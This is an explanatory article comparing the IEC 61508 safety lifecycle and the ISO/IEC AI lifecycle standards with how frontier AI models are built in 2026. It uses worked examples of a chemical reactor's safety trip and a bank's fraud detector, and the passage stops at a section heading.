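# AI lifecycle standards compared with the IEC 61508 safety lifecycle, and whether any fits frontier models

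## Lifecycle standards and how frontier models are built

A lifecycle standard sets out the work people do on a system from the first idea for it to its retirement. Engineers use these standards for factory control equipment, medical software and, since December 2023, artificial intelligence. Most come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national standards bodies that often publish jointly, sometimes with the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. ISO and IEC sell the full texts, but free previews contain the definitions and opening clauses. Readers who have not bought a standard rely on these previews, drafts, or other people's descriptions.

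A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding assistants. The companies that train these models have settled into their own sequence of work. Some lifecycle standards are meant to reduce risk to an acceptable level, while others organise work, so a standard might describe this sequence well and still do little for safety.

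### Stages and processes

A house goes through design, construction, occupation and demolition. These are stages, periods in its life that come in order. Inspection is a process, the same kind of work done for the same purpose in three of those stages. The architect checks the drawings during design, a building inspector checks the wiring during construction, and a surveyor checks the roof years after the owners have moved in. Inspection therefore can't be drawn as a single box on a timeline.

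The preview of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), defines a lifecycle as the evolution of a human-made thing from conception through retirement. A stage is a period within the lifecycle, tied to how complete the thing's description or construction is, and a process is a "set of interrelated or interacting activities that transform inputs into outputs". Retirement includes final disposal, withdrawal of support, replacement by a new system, and the installation of an upgrade. A company that replaces one version of an AI model with the next has therefore retired the old version, even if the product keeps its name.

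Lifecycle stages can overlap. ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), gives the example of agile software development, in which teams develop and operate a program at the same time. Development and operation still count as two stages, because each piece of functionality has to exist before a team can verify and deploy it. Teams can also return to an earlier stage, such as going back to design after finishing verification.

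### Process reference models

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 is a catalogue of thirty processes in four groups. Two processes cover buying and supplying, and six give projects their staff, infrastructure and other support. Eight cover project management, including planning, risk management and quality assurance. The other fourteen are technical and range from business analysis to disposal.

Each entry sets out a process's purpose, outcomes, activities and tasks. The purpose is the goal, which for the acquisition process is to obtain a product or service that meets the buyer's requirements. The outcomes are the results an observer could see if the process had succeeded. The activities are the work itself, and the tasks are the pieces of each activity. *DIP-AI* (Martins, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) draws on these standards to build a guide for the early stages of AI projects, and its condensed version of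 one process shows the level of detail. To define what stakeholders need, a team identifies the stakeholders, describes their needs and the context of use, ranks the needs, finds the constraints, decides how to measure performance, discusses the result and obtains agreement.

The software catalogue is 12207, *Systems and software engineering — Software life cycle processes*, whose second edition appeared in April 2026. Its processes have the same purposes and outcomes as those in 15288 but different activities and tasks. ISO/IEC 5338 adapts both standards to AI, though it still cites the 2017 edition of 12207.

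Both catalogues are process reference models, meaning that they leave the order of the processes to the user. To build a lifecycle model that suits the product, the user picks processes and can repeat them, run several at once or apply them separately to each component. For users who want a ready-made timeline, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle management — Part 1* (2024) offers guidance on six generic stages: concept, development, production, utilization, support and retirement.

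Two companies with completely different schedules can both conform to 15288. That suits a standard meant to cover both one-off and mass-produced systems. It also means that each company largely chooses the point at which a bad result should halt the work. ISO/IEC 5338 mentions in a note that stages can have entry and exit criteria, which depend on the system.

### Risk and the safety lifecycle

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, defines a shared vocabulary of danger for the committees that draft safety standards. With a metal-stamping press, for example, the harm is the injury, such as a crushed hand, and the hazard is the potential source of harm, here the closing plates. The risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Safety means freedom from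 any risk that is not tolerable, so a safe press can still hurt someone.

Guide 51 uses these terms to describe a repeated process. The designer identifies who will use the press, including people more vulnerable than the average worker, and how they will use and predictably misuse it. The designer then looks for every hazard, from installation through repair to disposal, estimates the risk of each, and reduces any intolerable risk until it is tolerable. The order of priority is fixed: designing the hazard out comes first, guards and protective devices second, and warnings and instructions last, because guards fail, people bypass them, and people do not always follow instructions.

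Risk means something else in the process catalogues. In 15288, it is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. A late delivery is a risk in that sense, so a company can run a thorough risk management process without considering injury.

A safety lifecycle is a set of phases, each with required inputs and outputs, meant to reduce risk to a tolerable level. The IEC 61508 lifecycle has sixteen phases, from concept to decommissioning. The standard covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand comes near. In *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, the safety engineer Fowler (2022) calls it probably the most widely accepted generic standard on functional safety.

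The order of the phases follows from arithmetic. Suppose an unprotected press would crush a hand once in ten years, and the tolerable rate is once in ten thousand years. The protections together must cut the rate a thousandfold. Engineers can't work out how reliable the light curtain has to be until they have estimated the first rate and set the second. Fowler argues that some safety practice in rail and air traffic control concentrates on how often protective systems fail and pays too little attention to how much risk they remove when they work. Even a curtain that never failed would leave some risk, because it could not deal with every hazardous situation, and a curtain that operates at the wrong moment can create a new danger. The safety requirements therefore have to come from the hazard analysis, and the design from the requirements, and a user who changed that order would lose the reason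 for trusting the result.

### How binding a standard is

The ISO/IEC Directives (2021) reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation can depart from a recommendation and still claim to conform to the document, but it must meet every requirement. Requirements must be objectively verifiable, so the Directives forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They also forbid committees from specifying a product's reliability when no known test could confirm it in a reasonably short time. A requirement that a chatbot "shall be sufficiently honest" would break the rule about wording, and a more precise requirement might well break the rule about tests.

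Publications also come in grades. An International Standard has gone through the full consensus procedure and usually contains requirements. A Technical Specification may contain requirements too, but it covers work that is still developing or on which the committee could not yet agree. ISO publishes these specifications for immediate use and to collect feedback, and may later turn them into full standards. A Technical Report provides only information, and the Directives do not allow it to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report on AI and functional safety, therefore has no requirements for a company to meet.

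None of these documents obliges anyone to follow it. A law or a contract can create the obligation by referring to the document.

### How a frontier model is made in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes development as running from initial training to monitoring and updates after release. The steps often overlap and draw on different resources, and different developers sometimes carry them out.

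Work starts with planning. Executives commit money and computing power, while researchers train small models to compare data mixtures and designs, and extrapolate from the results to estimate how a very large run will turn out. Meanwhile, the developer's engineers and data workers, who are often contractors, collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, clean them and convert them into a form a model can learn from. They filter out duplicates and harmful content, and can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, so developers make some safety decisions before the large training run begins.

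Pretraining is the first, large round of training on broad data, which gives a model most of its knowledge. The developer's research and infrastructure teams carry it out, and it needs so much computing power that policies on access to chips affect it more than they affect most other steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of six open models, some of which learned from about 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single phase. A further round, which the developers call mid-training, used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data in four steps, during which the amount of text that a model can handle at once grew from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

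In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour and skills using worked examples, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Research teams run this step, and some methods need a lot of data labelling by people. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the experts' findings, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

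Post-training is not sharply separated from earlier training. The K2-Horizon developers introduced data on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps towards a goal, during mid-training rather than waiting until post-training. Developers also disagree on what to call the stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, relies on guidance from a transparency index that counts "each identifiable step that constitutes a substantive change to the model" as a stage. That definition includes pretraining and post-training but excludes testing and release, which would both have a place in an ISO lifecycle.

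The developer's evaluation teams test its models, and outside specialists or government institutes also test some of them. The K2-Horizon team evaluated its models throughout development, not only between training and release, to track progress and catch regressions, and used the findings to guide later data and training. In 15288's terms, evaluation was a process that ran through several stages, as inspection does when a house is built.

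Next, the developer's own staff often use the model for coding and research before customers have it, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers will face. A model can therefore affect the world, and the development of its successor, before its release.

For release, product and security teams add system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model's weights (the numbers set in training). These include filters on user input, monitoring for misuse, and rules about who gets access. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. A company that publishes the weights gives up much of this control, since whoever runs the model decides which filters to keep.

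After release, the developer fixes faults, adjusts safeguards and replaces old versions. Other organisations, such as banks or software firms, may fine-tune the model (train it further for a narrower use) or connect it to their own tools and databases, perhaps knowing little about the original training data. ISO/IEC 5338 allows separate organisations to own and manage any subset of an AI system's stages. Safety across the whole chain is harder to ensure when the organisation that encounters a hazard did not train the model.

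The question for the standards is which lifecycle, if any, describes this work, and whether following it would make the resulting model safe.

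## IEC 61508: sixteen phases from concept to decommissioning

IEC 61508 is a standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. A safety function is an action that brings a machine or plant to a safe state, or keeps it in one, to protect against a particular hazardous event. For example, the automatic trip on a chemical reactor cuts off the feed when the pressure climbs too high. The reactor is the equipment under control, the thing whose hazards make the protection necessary. Fowler points out that this definition is broad enough to include a flow of road traffic, or of aircraft through a stretch of airspace.

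IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) does not cover electric shock from the safety equipment itself, or medical equipment that follows IEC's separate medical series. It requires analysts to consider sabotage when they look for hazards, but it has no requirements for the security measures that would prevent it, and it treats human factors only lightly. It also doesn't set the required reliability of any particular safety function, because that takes knowledge of the industry. Committees have written versions for process plants, machinery and road vehicles, and SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden's *Functional Safety* compares them. An industry without its own version can use IEC 61508 directly.

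### Three editions

IEC 61508 grew out of concerns about software. By the 1980s, most designers of control systems had turned to software, including for jobs on which lives depended, according to *An introduction to Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (2002), a guide from the safety equipment maker MTL Instruments Group. Proving the software correct was almost impossible, and people tended to assume that a plant that ran reliably was also safe. IEC set up one study of software and another of whole systems, merged them in the early 1990s and produced a draft in 1995. The draft required engineers to start from the risks instead of building a system as well as they could and assuming it was safe.

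IEC published Part 1 of the first edition in December 1998 and the second edition in April 2010. IEC 61508 has seven parts. Part 1 sets out the overall lifecycle, Part 2 gives the requirements for hardware, Part 3 gives those for software, and Part 4 contains the definitions. Parts 5 to 7 offer guidance.

Both editions of IEC 61508 have sixteen phases, but the second redefined phases 9 to 11. In the first edition (1998), these phases covered building electronic systems, protections that use other technology, and external measures, respectively. In the 2010 edition, phase 9 covers specifying the electronic systems, phase 10 covers building them, and phase 11 covers all other measures. Older guides, including MTL's, therefore place the building of electronic systems in phase 9.

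The third edition was close to publication in late 2026. IEC sent a first draft to its national committees in October 2022. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) warned fellow safety engineers that parts of the draft would make some people very unhappy. The committees voted on a revised draft (IEC, 2025) between February and May 2025. Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry for the third edition (2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates members to the British committee, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

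The 2025 draft has the same sequence of phase clauses as the 2010 edition. The changes are more detailed rules on staff competence and on the independence of people who check the work, and a statement of which kinds of AI software the standard covers.

### Phases 1 to 4: from the equipment to the safety requirements

Phase 1, concept, starts from what is already known about the equipment. For a chemical reactor, the team finds out which chemicals go in, how much heat they release, how the control system keeps the temperature steady, who works nearby and which laws apply. The team then produces a description thorough enough for all the later work. Fowler regards this phase as preparation for the safety assessment rather than part of it, and notes that it needs people who know how the plant runs.

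In phase 2, overall scope definition, the team uses that description to set the boundary of the analysis in a written scope. *Controlling Risks* (2012), a set of lecture slides from the US Particle Accelerator School (USPAS), says the team must decide which equipment, external events and kinds of initiating event to include. The reactor team might include a failure of the cooling water supply and leave out the road tankers that deliver the chemicals. IEC expects teams to move back and forth between this phase and the next, because the analysis often turns up something the scope left out.

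Phase 3 is the hazard and risk analysis, which covers the reactor and its ordinary control system without the protections. Within the scope, the team identifies hazardous events in normal running, during faults, and under foreseeable misuse or malicious action. It then traces the sequence leading to each event and estimates either the risk or the consequences. For example, the cooling might fail, causing the reaction to speed up and the pressure to burst the vessel. The output is a record of these events, their causes and their severity.

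Phase 4 turns the analysis into overall safety requirements. Each hazardous event gets an overall safety function, and the requirements specify what the function must achieve and how much it must reduce the risk, but not which technology to use. In Fowler's worked example, pedestrians need to cross a busy road, and the requirement is to keep them and moving traffic apart in time or in space. Traffic lights, a footbridge or a bypass would each meet it.

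IEC 61508 also limits how much credit the team can give the ordinary control system at this point. If the team claims that one of the system's functions fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, the control system becomes safety-related and has to meet the standard. A company therefore can't avoid paying for separate protection just by claiming that its ordinary controls are very reliable.

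### Phase 5: allocation

Allocation divides the required risk reduction among the measures that will provide it. It starts from the overall safety requirements and produces a list of measures, with a function for each and a limit on how often each electronic function may fail.

Suppose the reactor is over-pressured 0.5 times a year, or once every two years, and the vessel would burst each time if nothing intervened. The company has set the tolerable frequency of a burst at 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. Each occasion when the protections have to act is called a demand. Together, the protections may therefore fail on at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002 of demands.

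The reactor has a mechanical relief valve that opens under pressure and vents the vessel. It fails once in 100 demands. The electronic trip has to supply the rest of the reduction, so it may fail on at most 0.00002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.002 of demands, or one in 500. Engineers look that figure up in a table of safety integrity levels (SILs), four bands for how reliably a safety function must work. These are the bands for low-demand functions, which have to act no more than about once a year:

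| SIL | Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | Demands per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |

The trip needs SIL 2. Without the relief valve, it would have to meet the full 0.00002 target alone, which is SIL 4, so a fairly ordinary valve lowers the requirement on the electronics by two levels. IEC accepts no target below 0.00001 for a single electronic system because it holds that nobody can currently do better with relatively complex equipment. Functions that act often or continuously have a separate table in failures per hour, where SIL 2 runs from 0.0000001 to just under 0.000001.

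The trip has to meet its target as well as fall within the SIL 2 band. A trip that fails on 0.009 of demands is in the band, but the vessel would burst 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.009 = 0.000045 times a year, more than four times the tolerable frequency. The level applies to the safety function and its target, so a SIL 2 label on a pressure sensor does not by itself make the trip a SIL 2 function.

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the valve and the trip fail independently. If sticky residue blocks both the valve and the trip's pressure sensor on one demand in 1,000, the protections will fail together at least that often, which is fifty times the limit. Fowler notes that engineers often can't demonstrate independence during allocation because they haven't yet chosen the technology. In his reading, they should then give every safety function involved the highest SIL among them and treat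 the result as tentative until the design exists.

Engineers can use past records to estimate how often a simple hardware component fails. Software faults are systematic, meaning that the program fails every time the triggering conditions arise, and IEC accepts that in general nobody can put a probability on such failures. It still allows a company to claim that a function has met its numerical target if the company has met all of the standard's requirements. According to MTL's guide, the SIL therefore sets how rigorous software development has to be, from sound basic engineering and quality management at SIL 1 to much stricter methods at SIL 4.

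So nobody has measured the 0.002 for the program inside the trip. The figure rests on what IEC describes as experience and judgement from industrial practice. That is a reasonable basis for conventional control software, which engineers have built in similar ways for decades, but a much weaker one for claims about software built in a new way.

### Phases 6 to 11: plans and construction

Three planning phases run alongside the design work. Each uses the safety requirements and their allocation to produce a plan for a later phase. Phase 6 produces the plan for operation and maintenance, phase 7 the plan for validation, and phase 8 the plan for installation and commissioning.

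The designers need the maintenance plan early because the test interval affects which components they choose. The reactor's trip may sit idle for two years, so a broken sensor could go unnoticed until the trip was needed. Suppose such hidden faults appear once in 250 years on average and staff test the trip every year. Each fault then stays hidden for about half a year, so the trip is out of action for 0.5 ÷ 250 = 0.002 of the time, exactly its limit. With a test every three years, the figure would be 0.006. The designers may also have to add connections that let staff test the trip while the reactor is running.

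In phase 9, engineers write the system safety requirements specification. Starting from the allocation, they describe what the trip must do without specifying particular equipment. They set the pressure at which it acts, how quickly it must cut the feed, how it behaves during start-up and cleaning, and what it does if it loses power. Fowler recommends that they first show the trip would reduce the risk enough if it never failed, and only then set limits on its failures. This order matters because even a perfectly reliable trip is useless if it acts ten seconds too late.

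In phase 10, realisation, engineers build the trip from that specification. They choose the technology and architecture, calculate whether the design meets its target, prepare detailed drawings and write the software. Suppliers of generic parts, such as sensors, provide safety manuals with the data and conditions of use that the engineers need. This phase contains two smaller lifecycles, one for the electronic system and one for its software. The output is a finished trip, with evidence that it meets the specification.

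Phase 11 covers the other risk reduction measures, here the relief valve. Its input is the valve's share of the allocation, and its output is a working valve. IEC includes the phase in the lifecycle but leaves the detailed requirements to other standards. But the trip's target of 0.002 depends on the valve failing no more than once in 100 demands, so an error in phase 11 would undo careful work in phase 10. Fowler argues that such measures deserve the same rigour as the electronic systems, or an equivalent.

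### Phases 12 to 14: from installation to daily use

In phase 12, technicians follow the plan from phase 8 to install the finished protections on the reactor and bring them into working order. They record what they installed and any faults they corrected.

In phase 13, overall safety validation, the team follows the plan from phase 7 to check the installed protections against the overall safety requirements and their allocation. For example, the team might raise the pressure signal and time how long the feed valve takes to close. USPAS's slides add questions about people and procedures, such as whether operators have been trained and whether the plant has a procedure for managing changes. The output is a report that either confirms that the requirements are met or lists the discrepancies.

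Validation is different from the checks in phase 10. A trip can match its specification and still fail validation because the specification left out a hazard or because someone mounted the sensor in the wrong pipe.

Phase 14 is operation, maintenance and repair. Staff run the validated plant according to the plan from phase 6, test the protections on schedule, repair them and keep a dated record of tests, failures and demands. They can also use that record to check the original analysis. If the pressure passes its limit four times a year instead of 0.5, the vessel is eight times as likely to burst as estimated in the allocation, and the trip no longer counts as a low-demand function.

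### Phases 15 and 16: modification and decommissioning

Phase 15 begins with a request that describes a proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it might affect. Before anyone makes the change, the company performs an impact analysis to assess how it would affect functional safety and how much earlier work the team must repeat. If the change would affect functional safety, the team returns to the appropriate earlier phase and works forward from there. The outputs are a modified plant whose safety has been re-established and a record of the change.

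Suppose the company wants a new catalyst that speeds up the reaction. Gas would then build up so quickly that the relief valve would handle only nine demands in ten. The trip's limit would fall from 0.002 to 0.0002 (0.00002 ÷ 0.1), which is SIL 3, so the existing SIL 2 trip would no longer be good enough, even though the trip itself hasn't changed. The team would have to go back to the hazard and risk analysis in phase 3. Replacing the trip's pressure sensor with a different model might only take the team back to phase 10.

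In SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden's chart of the lifecycle, a single arrow runs from modification back to the "appropriate" phase. Under MTL's stricter account, modifying a working system means repeating everything from risk analysis to revalidation. The impact analysis determines how much of the lifecycle a company must repeat, so a company that wants to save time has a reason to play down the effects of a change. For software, IEC's third edition adds requirements on regression testing, in which engineers rerun earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work.

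Phase 16 is decommissioning or disposal. The input is a proposal to take the reactor out of service. The team again starts with an impact analysis, which includes the effects on neighbouring equipment, such as another vessel that might share the reactor's cooling water or alarm system. The protections must stay in place as long as the hazard does, so the team can't remove the trip until the chemicals are gone. The output is a plant that stays safe during and after the work, with records of how the team carried it out.

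### Management, verification and assessment

Some duties apply throughout the lifecycle and have no numbered box in the chart. The safety management clauses require the organisation to name the people responsible for each phase, ensure they are competent, and keep the documents the next team will need.

Every phase includes verification, a check that the phase's output satisfies the requirements that went into it. In phase 5, for example, the allocation must cover every overall safety function from phase 4. Verification catches mistakes before a later team builds on them.

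Functional safety assessment is a broader judgement, based on evidence, of whether the protections have achieved functional safety. The assessor must be independent of the work. MTL's guide describes three degrees of independence (a separate person, department or organisation), and the degree required depends on the SIL. Assessment covers the early phases as well as the finished equipment, so the assessor can object to a poor hazard analysis before anyone buys hardware. IEC's 2025 draft also sets minimum levels of independence for verification and validation, and adds a clause on audits.

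### What a company must show to conform

To conform, a company must show that it has met all the relevant requirements to the required level, such as the right SIL, and so has achieved the objectives of every clause. Independent bodies certify conformity, but IEC does not. A note in the 2025 draft suggests a safety case as one way to show conformity. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets the requirements in the setting where it will be used. MTL complained in 2002 that the first edition offered no guidance on safety cases.

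Under IEC 61508, a company may skip certain requirements for a low-complexity system if dependable field experience shows that the system can reach the necessary reliability and the company justifies skipping them.

A company may also replace the sixteen phases with a different lifecycle, as long as it specifies the alternative and still meets all the objectives and requirements. For example, it could merge the concept and scope phases or build the trip in several rounds, but it would still have to do the hazard analysis and work out how much risk reduction the reactor needs before setting the trip's SIL.

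Part 3 has the same rule for software, which *Using a goal based approach to improve the IEC 61508-3 software* quotes as "any software lifecycle model may be used". The paper criticises how this freedom works in practice. Part 3 sets out its requirements in waterfall order, with each step finished before the next begins, and manufacturers who work differently have trouble fitting their work to the text. The paper nevertheless finds no large obstacle to Scrum, a method of developing software in short repeated cycles, if those applying the standard are a little flexible.

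## ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 5338: stages and processes for AI systems

ISO and IEC describe the AI lifecycle in two documents. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) is mainly a dictionary of AI terms, with a short clause on the stages of an AI system's life. ISO/IEC 5338, which the same committee published in December 2023, is a catalogue of processes. They give people who build and buy AI a common vocabulary and a common list of the work involved, but neither starts from a machine and its hazards the way IEC 61508 does.

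A bank's fraud detector can illustrate both standards. The bank trains a model on past card payments and uses it to flag new ones that look fraudulent.

### The eight stages of ISO/IEC 22989

The free preview of ISO/IEC 22989 gives only the names of the stages. ISO/IEC 5338, which builds on the same stages, helps to fill in the details. So does *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for planning high-risk AI projects and cites the text of both standards.

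In the first stage, inception, the bank works out what it needs, who will be affected and what could go wrong. Elia and colleagues place business analysis and system requirements in this stage. According to ISO/IEC 5338, it ends with the decision whether to build an AI system, so the bank might conclude that a conventional program with a few fixed rules would be enough.

In design and development, the bank's data scientists prepare the payment records, choose a type of model and train it. In the next stage, verification and validation, the team tests whether the model works as expected. Despite its name, "validation data" in ISO/IEC 22989 is for comparing candidate models, and separate "test data" is for assessing the final one. A data scientist who reports a good result on validation data may only have picked the best of five candidates, which doesn't establish that the chosen model meets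 the bank's needs.

Deployment moves the model into the live payment system. During operation and monitoring, the model scores real payments while staff watch for faults. Continuous validation means repeatedly testing the model on the data it receives in use. In re-evaluation, the bank considers the results and decides what to change. 5338 notes that developers can repeat development and deployment several times during this stage to fix bugs and release updates. The last stage is retirement, and Elia and colleagues point out that in 22989 this includes replacing the model with a more advanced one.

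The lifecycle clause fills about five of the standard's sixty pages, and continuous validation, re-evaluation and retirement all begin on the same page. That leaves little room for the detailed inputs and outputs that IEC 61508 specifies for each phase. An annex maps the stages to the AI system lifecycle of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

Users also redraw the stages to suit their work. In *MQG4AI*, Elia and colleagues use six phases: conceptualisation, data, development, deployment, maintenance and decommissioning. They give data its own phase because its quality keeps affecting the model's quality. They also drop verification and validation as a separate stage and test during development. Their example is a robustness test, in which the team feeds the model deliberately altered data. This involves preparing the data as well as measuring performance, so it doesn't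 fit neatly after development. The developers of K2-Horizon likewise evaluated their models throughout training.

### The draft amendment on generative AI

ISO and IEC published 22989 in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The committee has since drafted an amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), which adds terms such as "generative AI system", "large language model", "prompt" and "token". It defines a foundation model as an "AI model that can be used for or readily adapted to a wide range ...", in one or more domains. According to a note, such a model is usually trained on a large amount of data, either with labels or with labels that the software derives from the data itself (for example, by hiding a word and training the model to predict it). Another note says that a foundation model's uses need not involve generating anything. For example, a bank could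 use one only to classify payments as suspicious or ordinary.

Frontier models clearly fit this definition. So do many much weaker models, because the definition sets no threshold for capability, computing power or risk.

The amendment probably does not change the eight lifecycle stages. It adds definitions to clause 3 and explanations to clause 5, whereas the lifecycle is in clause 6. *Information technology* (2025), the entry for the draft from the German standards body DIN, mentions only the added generative AI terms in its abstract.

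If so, ISO will still have no separate set of stages for an AI model. The draft distinguishes a model from the AI system that uses it, but the stages in 22989 describe a system. Suppose the bank builds its fraud detector on a foundation model from another company. The bank's system has its own inception, testing and retirement, but the other company may have spent a year training and testing the model before the bank begins.

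The draft also adds a short passage on AI alignment, which it defines as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations. It describes safety alignment as the part that puts safeguards into the system and its use. The passage is part of the discussion of AI's effects on society, so it introduces alignment as a concept without assigning it to a lifecycle stage.

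National bodies voted on the draft amendment from 25 August to 17 November 2025. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry still lists it as unpublished, with the European version due on 17 March 2027. The 2022 text therefore remains the reference, and the amendment cannot yet be cited as an International Standard. DIN also lists a second amendment, begun on 26 October 2025, but does not give its subject.

### The 33 processes of ISO/IEC 5338

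ISO/IEC 5338 takes the thirty processes in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the general standard for system lifecycle processes, and adds three for AI. All three are technical processes, which brings that group from fourteen to seventeen.

| Group | Number | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | Acquisition; supply |
| Organisational project-enabling | 6 | Life cycle model management; infrastructure management; portfolio management; human resource management; quality management; knowledge management |
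| Technical management | 8 | Project planning; project assessment and control; decision management; risk management; configuration management; information management; measurement; quality assurance |
| Technical | 17 | Business or mission analysis; stakeholder needs and requirements definition; system requirements definition; system architecture definition; design definition; system analysis; **knowledge acquisition**; **AI data engineering**; implementation; integration; verification; transition; validation; **continuous validation**; operation; maintenance; disposal |

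The three processes in bold are specific to AI and have no direct counterpart in the older catalogues. Knowledge acquisition collects human expertise for the model, and AI data engineering obtains and prepares its data.

ISO/IEC 5338 takes its generic processes unchanged from 15288 and its software counterpart, 12207. Its entry on infrastructure management, for example, is a single sentence that refers the reader to those two standards. A company therefore needs both of them to follow 5338. The reference to 12207 is dated, so only the 2017 edition applies, and the changes ISO made in 2026 don't carry over.

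Modified processes keep the purpose they have in the older standards and come with a subclause called "AI-specific particularities". Acquisition, for example, covers buying products and services in the older standards, and 5338 extends it to buying data. If our bank buys labelled payment records from another company, it has to consider who holds the rights to them, whether the supply will continue and how to tell whether a delivery is good enough. The standard describes contracts for datasets and the acceptance of datasets as very difficult to formalise.

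Other particularities concern the uncertainty of building a model. Project plans should leave some flexibility, because nobody can predict how many rounds of experiments the team will need. Teams should manage datasets and data preparation scripts as knowledge, and document experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them. Suppliers and customers should discuss who will monitor the system and step in if its performance varies with live data.

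Most of this advice uses the word "should". In the agreement and organisational processes, the outcomes, activities and tasks that "shall apply" are those of the older standards, 15288 and 12207, and the AI-specific text is mostly recommendations. The binding requirements for these processes are therefore largely the same as they would be for a payroll system. The bank could conform without writing down its experiments as 5338 recommends, provided it met the knowledge management requirements in the older standards.

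### What sets AI systems apart

ISO/IEC 5338 justifies the changes with eight traits of AI systems. The first is measurable potential decay, which means that the desired behaviour a model imitates can change, and the developer can measure the resulting gap by checking inputs and outputs. The standard acknowledges that the needs behind ordinary software also change, but it treats the ability to measure the gap as unique to AI models. That seems too strong, since a bank can compare an old rule-based filter with later fraud reports in the same way.

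Evolving requirements have a greater effect on the order of work. Developers of AI systems often write a partial specification, show a prototype and refine the specification, then keep refining it after release as people meet situations that nobody foresaw. A team following IEC 61508 could also work iteratively, but it would have to return to the hazard analysis for each new requirement, a step that ISO/IEC 5338 doesn't describe.

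Machine learning systems are also probabilistic. Their decisions are sometimes wrong even when nothing has broken, and formal tests of correctness can provide only limited guarantees. They rely on data because developers don't program their behaviour directly. Systems built from hand-written rules are instead knowledge-intensive, because an expert's mistake goes straight into the rules. The standard calls both kinds "incomprehensible" because their behaviour emerges indirectly from the data or from the interaction of the rules, so people may find it hard to predict or explain.

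Another trait is potential autonomy. AI systems can make complex decisions quickly enough to replace human decisions, so they may need extra attention to qualities such as safety, security and fairness. This attention matters more when a system is more likely to do harm. Safety integrity levels rest on a similar idea, but the passage sets no levels or threshold. The remaining trait is novelty. Organisations may lack the skills to build or use AI, and enthusiasm can lead them to overlook its risks.

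All of these traits except knowledge intensity, which concerns hand-written rules, apply to a frontier model, and some apply more strongly than they do to a fraud detector. The bank's requirements may change when criminals change their methods, whereas a general-purpose model can encounter an unforeseen situation whenever a customer thinks of a new use for it.

### Continuous validation

In ISO/IEC 5338's outline for machine learning, verification tests the model before deployment, and continuous validation tests it for as long as it is in use. ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 5338 differ on when continuous validation is necessary.

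An example lifecycle in ISO/IEC 22989 includes a continuous validation stage for systems with continuous learning, meaning systems that keep training during operation. If a bank's fraud detector adjusts itself every night, the model running in June is no longer the one the bank tested in January, so someone has to validate the new version.

ISO/IEC 5338 removes that condition. A model that never changes can still get worse at its job, and the standard lists three problems that continuous validation can then detect. The first is data drift, a change in the inputs. For example, the bank may have trained the detector when one payment in ten came from a phone, and now four in ten do. The second is concept drift, a change in the right answer for the same input. For example, a run of small payments used to be innocent, until criminals began to test stolen cards that way. The third is a technical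 malfunction, such as a data feed that starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros.

The bank would need two kinds of check. It can immediately compare today's payments with the training data, which gives early warning of data drift but does not show how much, if at all, the detector's decisions have suffered. To find that out, the bank must compare the decisions with what really happened, and it may not learn of a missed fraud until a customer complains weeks later.

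The interval between checks makes a large difference. Suppose 1,000 frauds occur each month, and the detector catches 900 in its first month and 30 fewer each month after that, until retraining fully restores it. If the bank checks and retrains every three months, it misses an extra 0 + 30 + 60 = 90 frauds per quarter, or 360 a year. If it waits a full year, it misses an extra 1,980, with the monthly number rising from 0 in the first month to 330 in the twelfth.

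Under project planning, the bank should allow for the work of setting up continuous validation before the detector goes live. When validation results are poor, the maintenance process covers the remedy, which 5338 puts in the single step "(re)train and tune model". Elia and colleagues similarly use evaluation results as a possible trigger for a new round of lifecycle planning.

The broader rule suits frontier models better. A chatbot's weights can stay fixed from one release to the next, so on the narrower reading of 22989 its developer could skip the stage, even though users keep finding new tasks for the model and new ways around its safeguards, and other companies connect it to new tools. But measurement is harder than it is for the bank, because a payment turns out to be fraudulent or not, while many of a chatbot's answers have no agreed correct version to compare them with. The developer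 would also first have to decide what counts as decay.

### Conformance without a prescribed lifecycle

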